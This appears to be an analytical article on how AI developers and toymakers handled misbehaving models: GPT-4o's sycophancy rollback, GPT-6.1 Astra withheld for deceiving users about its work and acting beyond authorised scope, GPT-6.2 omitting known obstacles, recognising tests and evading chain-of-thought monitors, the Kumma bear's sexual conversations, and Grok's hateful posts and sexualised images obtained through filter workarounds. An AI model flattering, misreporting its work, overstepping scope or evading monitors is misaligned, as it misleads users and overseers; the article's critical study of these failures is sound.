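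OpenAI called this an early assessment. It does not appear to have published the real weights, or an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI also found that memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The explanation is plausible and unusually specific, but outsiders can't confirm it.

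### Why the tests passed

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it, and the checks failed for different reasons.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot.

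The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users, such as requests for help with an attack. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A chatbot encouraging a user's unwise plan doesn't involve a malicious user, and may not involve a high-stakes question of that kind. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

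OpenAI then ran an A/B test, as Scatter Lab had with Luda. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. But the new version had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, so the test largely repeated the measurement that had helped to cause the fault. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

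Such ratings also capture a user's first reaction better than the later consequences. The would-be shopkeeper may be delighted with ChatGPT's praise at first, but not if the shop later closes. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post-mortem that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Only the fourth check turned up any sign of a problem. Experienced staff talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but a few said that the model "felt" slightly off. The evaluations and the A/B test had produced good results, and OpenAI released the update despite the staff's vague unease, mainly because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

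OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong, then written a few dozen prompts to check. Sycophancy was a familiar risk, and OpenAI wrote that it had been discussing it in connection with GPT-4o "for a while". The decision to release is easier to criticise in hindsight, though. A company that stopped a release whenever a few testers felt uneasy might never release anything, and these testers had no failure rate to support their view.

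### What the rollback restored

One clear advantage of a rollback over other fixes is that the company knows roughly how the restored version will behave, because people have already used it. That doesn't mean the behaviour was good. The earlier GPT-4o had also gone through OpenAI's launch process before that process included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI called it "more balanced", but only in comparison with the version it had just removed, and gave no failure rate for either.

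Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, examined this problem on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He wrote that ChatGPT had been encouraging delusions of grandeur and self-harm, and asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. In his own tests after the rollback, ChatGPT could still agree with users too much, but it could also contradict them too much. The excessive contradiction is a form of over-correction, though it is hard to tell which of OpenAI's changes that week caused it.

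Sycophancy and a tendency to contradict users are closely related faults. Suppose a tester repeatedly asks ChatGPT to choose the better of two equally good names for a cat, mentioning one name as a favourite in half of the runs and the other name in the rest. A model unaffected by the tester's preference should match it in about 50 of 100 runs. A sycophantic model might match it in 90, and a contrary one in 10. In both cases the user's opinion largely decides the answer, when it should have no effect.

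A test of a fix that counted only agreement with the user would give the contrary model the best score of the three, although its answers are no more independent than the flattering model's. An average across tasks can also mislead. If a model matched the user in 90 of 100 runs on cats' names and in 10 of 100 on holiday destinations, its average would be 50, which looks perfect. A useful test therefore has to report each task separately and treat a large deviation from 50 in either direction as a failure.

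### The promised changes

OpenAI said that it would add evaluations of sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block it
- add an optional "alpha" phase in some cases, so that interested users could give direct feedback before a launch
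- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's first and most important promise was to stop a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have been enough to stop the launch. But OpenAI did not specify how serious a problem had to be, so it kept a great deal of discretion.

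The last promise is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the notes that come with an update. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April changes because it expected them to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Most of the other changes are internal, so outsiders can see them only if OpenAI publishes the results.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

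When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time on prompts designed to draw them out, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In a sample of real conversations, it found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

This is much better evidence than the company offered for the rollback, because it measures the right fault and has a baseline. The baseline also shows that GPT-4o still flattered users on about one in seven of these prompts, months after OpenAI had put the "more balanced" model back. The rollback had clearly not removed the tendency, though the rate in everyday use was presumably lower, since OpenAI had chosen difficult prompts.

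The test may overstate GPT-5's improvement, because OpenAI had trained the model by scoring its replies for sycophancy and rewarding low scores. If the test defined sycophancy in a similar way, GPT-5 would do better on it than on kinds of flattery that OpenAI had not thought of. OpenAI reported the results from real conversations only as relative changes, so a 75% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. It also gave no figure for the April update, so readers can't tell how much worse that update was than the versions before and after it.

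Outside tests suggest that the rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the task. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested models by asking them to prove mathematical theorems that had been altered to make them false. A sycophantic model accepts the false theorem and produces a "proof". Even GPT-5, the best model tested, did this 29% of the time. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of less than 6%, because accepting a false theorem is a different kind of deference from praising somebody's plan. Some of the false proofs may also result from a failure to notice the error rather than from sycophancy.

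Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, tested several older OpenAI models in the summer of 2025. It found some sycophancy in nearly every model from either company. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers and was less sycophantic than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had no obvious motive to favour a competitor's model, which makes its finding about o3 more credible. But it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which affected what counted as sycophancy. It also did not test GPT-5.

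When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as an ordinary retirement, not because of the model's behaviour. Many users objected. Some preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, and some described losing it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The company announced no new fix for sycophancy, although its own test had just shown that GPT-4o was more than twice as sycophantic as GPT-5.

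The protests show the commercial pressure against this kind of fix. The customers who complained expressed much the same preference that users' thumbs-up ratings had shown in April. Their complaints don't prove that they wanted flattery, because a model can be warm without being dishonest. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier in August. It said internal tests found no increase in sycophancy but gave no figures in that announcement.

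OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said only about 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

Sycophancy scores have since become harder to compare from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model of September 2026, has headings for deception, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and conversations about mental health, but none in its safety and alignment sections mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may measure it as part of something else, perhaps the mental health conversations, where agreeing with a distressed user can do the most damage. But the report has no obvious place to find a figure to compare with GPT-4o's 14.5%.

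### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI again had to decide whether to release a model that did well on some measures but misbehaved on others. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

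The public never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so this is not a withdrawal followed by a relaunch. OpenAI withheld one model and later released a successor. The case still belongs here because it tests the promise of May 2025 to block launches over behaviour. (The name can confuse, since OpenAI published a safety report for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.)

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal about two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on both.

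The first was that the model sometimes deceived users about what it had or had not done. This can be more serious than flattery in an agent, which works through a task on its own. If a user asks it to repair a program and run all the tests, and it falsely reports that it has run them, the user may put faulty software into service.

OpenAI calls the second fault "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. An agent with this fault might upload a confidential spreadsheet to a file-conversion website when the user had asked only for a chart.

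According to Zeff, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI still held it back because of bad results on behaviour, which is an encouraging change from its decision in April 2025. Deception was also one of the problems OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier because OpenAI had test results. In 2025, the only warning was a feeling among some testers. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI had results from two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on how the model reported its actions. Having these tests is an improvement, and OpenAI may have added them partly because of what it learned from the GPT-4o update. But the harder part of its promise was to stop a launch when testers are uneasy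 and the measurements look fine, and the Astra case doesn't show whether OpenAI would do that.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a failure rate for either fault, or a system card for the model, so outsiders have to rely on its account of why it cancelled the launch. There is some reason to believe that account, because cancelling a flagship model is expensive and telling a newspaper that the model deceived users is embarrassing. But outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short of the standard.

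### GPT-6.2 Astra

The successor arrived seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a retrained version of the cancelled model or came from separate work, so they don't know what kind of fix, if any, OpenAI applied.

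According to OpenAI's summary of the card's main findings, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that involve working as an agent, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The card has a separate section on "blocker deception", which appears to be OpenAI's name for this behaviour.

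The second finding is uncomfortably similar to the first fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that can't open one of ten files and delivers a summary without mentioning the missing file has left out a known obstacle and misled the user about what it did. The two evaluations may measure different things, and an omission is usually less serious than an invented result. But OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra, then released another model that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way.

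OpenAI may have had good reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra could be far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Showing this would require comparing GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, but the summary compares the new models only with GPT-6 Astra.

Measured against that baseline, the result resembles a rollback. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it had fallen below its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly returned to the earlier level. But Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports in detail, thought GPT-6 Astra had already seemed "pretty misaligned". He also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems to become harder as models improve.

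One finding in the card supports part of his argument. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and such a model may behave better in a test than in use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The effect on the alignment scores is unknown, but these findings make equal scores weaker evidence that the two models behave alike.

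OpenAI also found that the new models were worse than earlier ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Before the launch, it disclosed this regression and tried to repair it by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz judged that the adjustment partly mitigated the problem. Stricter refusals can also block harmless requests.

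The public record for the three models is uneven.

| Model | Released | What OpenAI made public about its behaviour | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | A system card, with several tests of deception | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Two faults, named in an interview | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | A system card that discloses several regressions | UK AI Security Institute |

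The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. Neither is part of OpenAI, so their work is closer to an independent retest than anything available for the restored GPT-4o in 2025.

Other people can now test GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI offers it through ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface. A tester can fairly easily check whether it reports obstacles by giving it a task with a deliberate one, such as a locked file or a broken link, and seeing whether its final report mentions the problem. Because the tester put the obstacle there, there is little room to dispute the correct answer. Sycophancy is harder to judge, because people can reasonably disagree about how much praise an essay deserves.

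### Whether the promise held

OpenAI has kept much of its promise to block launches over behaviour. Before the GPT-4o update, it used its deception tests mainly to track progress. By September 2026, its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model could fail the evaluation before staff began to rely on it. OpenAI cancelled a flagship release that month. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, also lists alignment tests among the precautions for models in internal use.

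OpenAI has also become better at explaining known limitations. In April 2025 it made a major change to ChatGPT's personality with hardly any explanation. The GPT-6.2 card lists the models' weaker jailbreak resistance and less complete reports among its main findings, where customers are likely to see them.

The weak point is OpenAI's standard for releasing a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a regression in honesty, but released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a regression in reporting obstacles. Both decisions could follow from one sensible rule, such as a maximum failure rate for each kind of deception. Or OpenAI may have made a new judgement each time, with more pressure to release something after cancelling one launch. Outsiders can't tell which without the threshold and GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

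## The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, did not control the model behind its talking teddy bear, Kumma, so it could not retrain the model or hold it back, as OpenAI could with its own models. The bear costs $99. When a child holds down a button in its paw and talks, it sends the words over the internet to a language model and plays the answer through a speaker zipped inside. In autumn 2025 that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, unless the buyer chose another on FoloToy's website.

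OpenAI says in its guidance that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, but it let other companies build its models into toys as long as they kept minors safe.

### How PIRG tested the bear

On 13 November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its annual report on dangerous toys. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, three of which worked well enough to test: Kumma; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the chatbot Grok.

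The researchers asked each toy about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and others during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, though experts in child development endorsed the approach. The researchers set the user's age to five on the other two toys, but Kumma had no age setting.

| Topic | Kumma | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 |
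|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find dangerous objects | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Plastic bags | Plastic bags and matches |
| Adult topics early in a conversation | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the child to an adult |
| Adult topics in a long conversation | Discussed many sexual topics in detail | Kept to its limits | Remembered too little to have one |

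Kumma's answers about dangerous objects were milder than some headlines suggested. When asked about knives, it said they might be in a kitchen drawer or a knife block and added that a child should ask an adult for help. The most worrying of these answers was a step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, which came with a warning that matches were for grown-ups. Kumma gave it after the researchers switched the bear to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral.

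Kumma was running on GPT-4o during the sexual conversations. One began with the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent ideas for a date. When the researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma explained the term, listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, some an hour long, Kumma became more graphic and raised sexual ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

Murray and colleagues accept that a young child is unlikely to ask such questions. But a child might repeat a word heard from an older sibling, and then it would matter a great deal that the bear tends to take up the subject and escalate it.

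Both models therefore failed in at least one way, but the published results can't show which was safer. The report includes no GPT-4o answer to the question about lighting a match, no long sexual conversation with Mistral Large, and no failure rate for either model. Murray and colleagues note that the toys answered the same question differently at different times, and they call their examples "simply a sample".

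### Failures that take ten minutes to appear

OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. At the start, that includes little except the toymaker's instructions and the child's question. After forty minutes, it also includes a long, friendly chat in which each topic may have been only slightly more adult than the last, and the model tends to continue that pattern.

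Kumma's behaviour fits this explanation, but PIRG's test doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. In the most explicit conversations, the researcher also raised several sexual topics and asked about them more persistently. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to ask identically worded questions at the end of many conversations of different lengths.

The other toys suggest that a long conversation need not end this way. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, and if the rocket ran on a model similar to Kumma's, Curio's own safeguards probably made the difference. Miko 3 usually forgot earlier prompts, so users could not lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. FoloToy could have achieved the same effect without access to GPT-4o's internals by limiting how much of the conversation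 it sent to the model. The bear would have been less engaging, however, because it would soon have forgotten details such as a child's favourite colour.

When conversations are long, the failure rate also depends on how the tester measures it. Suppose a tester holds ten conversations with a bear, each containing 100 replies, and in two of them the last ten replies are sexual. The failure rate is 2% if the tester counts replies and 20% if the tester counts conversations. If the tester asks only opening questions, the rate is zero. A parent would probably care most about the 20%, but a company could truthfully advertise 2% or zero.

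Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews children's media and technology, tested Miko 3 and two other AI toys, Grem and Bondu, but not Kumma. It judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. This is a share of outputs, so it does not show how many conversations included an unsuitable one.

PIRG advises parents to try an AI toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child, because 15 minutes isn't enough. In PIRG's next report, from December 2025, Alilo's talking rabbit took 20 minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma, according to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. A 15-minute test would have missed the rabbit's problem.

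### Off sale for less than two weeks

FoloToy quickly said that it would suspend sales of "the affected product" and begin an internal safety audit, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. It then told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and was carrying out a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", as Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI also cut off FoloToy's access to its models and told PIRG that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*.

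On 25 November, twelve days after the report, FoloToy announced on LinkedIn that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week" of review and testing (Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*). The version on FoloToy's website omits the length of the review.

A week is a short time to test for this kind of fault. One person working 40 hours could hold about 40 conversations of an hour each. FoloToy was auditing its whole range, and Kumma offered a choice of models, so that person could have held only a few conversations with each combination of toy and model. The company may have used a larger team, or a program that played the part of the child, but it has not described its method.

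According to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*, FoloToy also boasted in its statement that it was the only one of the three companies in PIRG's review to suspend sales. It deserves some credit, since no regulator had ordered it to stop, but its bear had done much worse than the other two toys.

### What FoloToy changed

A company that rents its AI model has fewer ways to fix a product than one that trains its own. FoloToy could not retrain GPT-4o, so it had to switch models or change the software around the model.

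FoloToy seems to have done both. Its new safety rules go out through the cloud, so they can reach bears that families already own, an advantage over an ordinary toy repair. In an article the following month, FoloToy added that it had tightened its limits on topics and that users could not change the protections. It also said that these rules, rather than the behaviour of any one model, determine what is safe for a child.

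That is a sensible design for a toy with interchangeable models. But FoloToy told PIRG that it did not use the filters OpenAI offers to developers, so the design depends heavily on the company's own filter. FoloToy has not published failure rates for that filter or for the bear as a whole, from before or after the changes. It also has not released its test questions or named an outside auditor.

Public reports leave it unclear which model the relaunched bear used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website. A few days later, eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported, citing the same website, that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be true if Coze was the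 default and GPT-5.1 was an option.

The menu suggests that OpenAI had ended FoloToy's suspension within two weeks. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had done so, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any conditions for FoloToy's return. OpenAI may have demanded evidence in private or accepted FoloToy's word.

Landymore suspected that replacing GPT-4o accounted for most of the safety overhaul. The change could well have helped, because GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, and a less sycophantic model might be slower to follow a user into an unsuitable subject. But those tests measured how the model responds to users who want agreement, not how GPT-5.1 behaves after talking with a child through a teddy bear for forty minutes.

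### The retest

FoloToy reports that PIRG called the retested bear "better behaved". If that is accurate, Kumma probably did improve, because PIRG has no obvious reason to flatter the company.

It is much harder to tell by how much. FoloToy's article does not report how many conversations PIRG held, how long they lasted or which model the bear was using. Neither it nor Landymore's account of PIRG's December report gives results by topic. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) mentions only that FoloToy had made changes after its audit. If PIRG held only short conversations, it would not have tested Kumma in long ones, where the bear had failed most seriously. Even a thorough retest on one model would not show what the bear would say on another.

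Nobody else seems to have published a test of the relaunched bear. A useful test would repeat PIRG's original questions on every model in the menu, at the start of a conversation and after an hour, then try new questions on the same subjects. It would also record how often Kumma refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the kiss in *Sleeping Beauty*.

### Who has to show that the toy is fixed

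Three kinds of company can withdraw an AI toy, and each controls something different.

FoloToy can stop selling Kumma, but to affect the bears already sold it must also change or shut down its online service. In its statements about the pause, the company mentions only sales.

The model supplier can affect those toys at once, because they cannot answer without a model. In this respect, OpenAI's suspension was the stronger measure. But a Kumma's owner could choose another supplier's model, and Mistral's model had given the instructions for lighting a match.

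FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website, so no outside retailer could stop selling the toy without the company's agreement. Miko 3 was on sale at Walmart, Target and Amazon, which could have asked its maker for test results.

None of these companies had to prove anything to the public before Kumma returned. Murray and colleagues explain that in the United States, outside laboratories must test and certify children's products against safety standards, such as the limit on lead. But FoloToy decided for itself when the bear's conversation was safe enough.

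The division also makes it easy for each company to rely on another. OpenAI's policies leave the toymaker to keep minors safe, while the toymaker depends on a model whose training it cannot inspect. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, yet it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings. Somebody has to test the finished toy, with the model, instructions and filter working together. FoloToy was in the best position to do this, but it also had the most to lose from a bad result just before Christmas.

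Suppliers could ask for such a test before they let a toymaker use their models. In March 2026, PIRG found that the major AI companies required only an email address and a credit card from developers, and its researchers built chatbots for an imaginary AI teddy bear in 15 minutes (da Costa, *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). Fairplay, a child advocacy group, has asked the makers of AI toys to disclose how they test them. Until the makers do so, a parent who wants to know whether Kumma is fixed has to follow PIRG's advice and spend an hour talking to the bear.

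## Grok's repeated failures in text and images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, who also controls the social network X. FoloToy rented the model in its teddy bear, but xAI trains its own model, writes the system prompt and runs the app and website. It can therefore apply any of the five kinds of fix everywhere Grok is available. Grok failed in public in May and July 2025 and again that winter. Each time, xAI focused its fix on Grok's X account, where most people had seen the failure.

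Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people usually talk to a system like ChatGPT in private, whereas anyone on X can mention Grok in a thread and get a public reply. Other users therefore see Grok's failures immediately. The paper cites an analysis of 41,000 of these public exchanges, in which people mostly wanted information, a fact-check or help in a debate.

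### South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, the account began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI explained that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the account's system prompt, which told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It removed the instruction and promised three further measures:

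- publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub
- preventing employees from changing the prompt without a review
- setting up a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock and deal with any that automated checks missed.

Deleting the instruction removed the immediate cause, so xAI's extra measures were meant to prevent another incident. They were more specific than most of the promises Microsoft and Scatter Lab made. Outsiders could confirm that xAI had published the prompts, but not that the published text was everything the model received.

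### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's X account praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and stopped the account from replying in text, although it could still post pictures. Users could still chat with Grok privately.

Many people blamed a line that xAI had added to the published system prompt two days earlier, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the line that day. But when it apologised on 12 July, it instead blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had restored old instructions not to worry about offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so in a thread full of extremist posts, Grok matched their tone. The old instructions were active for about 16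 hours.

xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, reorganised the software and rerun the posts and threads that had set off the replies. This is a regression test, and a sensible one, because the fault depended on what other users had written earlier in the thread. The company does not appear to have published the results, a failure rate or any test on new threads. Text replies returned within days. xAI soon had to change the prompt again, because its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its own.

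If xAI's explanation is right, it was reasonable to suspend Grok on X and leave it running elsewhere. The old instructions were for the account on X, so the private chatbot would not have received them.

### Which May remedy should have caught it

Publishing the prompts could not have exposed the old instructions, because the software added those instructions separately. Publication may also have misled outsiders, who could see one provocative line and reasonably took it for the cause.

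The review of prompt changes came closer to preventing the July failure. As xAI described it in May, the review covered employees' edits to the prompt, but in July a software update changed the text the model received. A review of all the text sent to the model, whichever part of the system added it, would have had a good chance of stopping the update.

Monitoring should have caught the failure whatever its cause, because the people watching can spot a hateful reply without knowing why Grok produced it. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and it disabled the account's text replies that afternoon. That was too slow for a team that was supposed to be watching at all hours.

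xAI may have had too few people to monitor Grok around the clock. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping even one person on watch for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. However, the monitoring team may have been separate from the safety team, and xAI has not published the monitoring team's size.

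### Sexualised pictures of real people

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing pictures. People on X began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, with requests that Grok undress or sexualise the person. Fontana and colleagues explain that this was worse than an ordinary "nudifier" app because a single public reply, often beneath the victim's own post, was enough to create and publish a fake picture. Previously, someone had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then publish it somewhere else.

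In one of the earliest counts, Reuters journalists looked at the public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes around midday on a Friday and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, according to DW. The count covers only this kind of request and includes failed attempts.

Later estimates were based on the images themselves. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, which is about 200,000 a day. Reuters' ten-minute count works out to fewer than 15,000 attempts a day, so it probably missed most of the problem.

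The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its total is higher than the newspaper's partly because it was not limited to women. The estimate for children is based on only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, though the low end would still be about 19,000. Vergnolle reports "at least 23,000", which is firmer than the method allows.

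These figures cover only what Grok produced in public, and nobody outside the company could count the pictures people made in the private app. They also don't show how many abusive requests Grok refused, so they measure the volume of its output but not its failure rate.

### The limit to paying users and the January measures

In early January, X limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. This can reduce abuse, since fewer people have access and those who do have given payment details. But while Google had a new image model when it brought back Gemini's pictures of people for paying customers, X's subscribers could still make the same pictures as before. In a later lawsuit, the state of Virginia argued that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, which reached a similar conclusion and also found that users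 chose substitute words to get past Grok's safeguards.

On 14 January, X announced broader measures. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. X also announced restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not list those places. The announcement gave no test results. The next day, Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

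Musk said that with adult settings switched on, Grok allows "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", according to Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts*. Under this rule, the model has to keep the ability to draw sexual images, and the system around it must work out whether the person is real. This is hard when a user only describes somebody in words. It should be much easier when a user uploads a photograph to edit, because the system could treat everyone in it as real.

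### Nine reporters and their own photographs

Reuters tested the private chatbot on this kind of request and published its report, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), on 3 February. The Irish Examiner ran a detailed version, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

Six male and three female reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The reporters had all agreed to take part, but they told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In some prompts they added that the person was shy or a victim of abuse, or that they meant to use the picture to humiliate the person. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any.

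| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |
| Of these, after a warning that the person was vulnerable | 31 | Not reported |
| Of these, after being told the aim was to degrade the person | 17 | Not reported |

The warnings make the result worse for xAI because they ruled out the possibility that users were editing photographs of themselves, which might otherwise explain why a chatbot would produce a swimwear picture. In 17 cases, the prompts also stated a harmful purpose. In one exchange, Grok continued after a reporter wrote that the person had seen the pictures and was crying.

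It was often unclear why Grok did not comply. It replied that a request was inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or drew a different, apparently invented person. An error message could come from a filter or from an overloaded server, so safeguards may not explain all 24 prompts that failed to produce a sexualised image.

The reporters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Gemini refused even though Google had by then relaxed some of its limits on pictures of real people. The comparison shows that the requests were not especially hard to recognise and that a working safeguard was possible with the technology of the time.

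The test can't show whether the measures improved the chatbot, or by how much, because the first round began on the day X announced them and nobody had put the same prompts to Grok before then. The lower figure in the second round could reflect a quiet change by xAI, different prompts or chance. The second round took place five days after Reuters first asked for comment, so xAI had some warning. Neither X nor xAI answered when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the rounds, and xAI repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

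The test shows that two weeks after the announcement, the private chatbot still complied with most of these requests. It can't show what Grok would have done where X applied its location-based restrictions, because the reporters worked in only two countries.

### One company, several surfaces

Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing pictures on the same scale. X's measures had apparently worked much better there than in the private chatbot. Tests in January by the research group AI Forensics, WIRED and The Verge also found that Grok behaved differently depending on how users accessed it.

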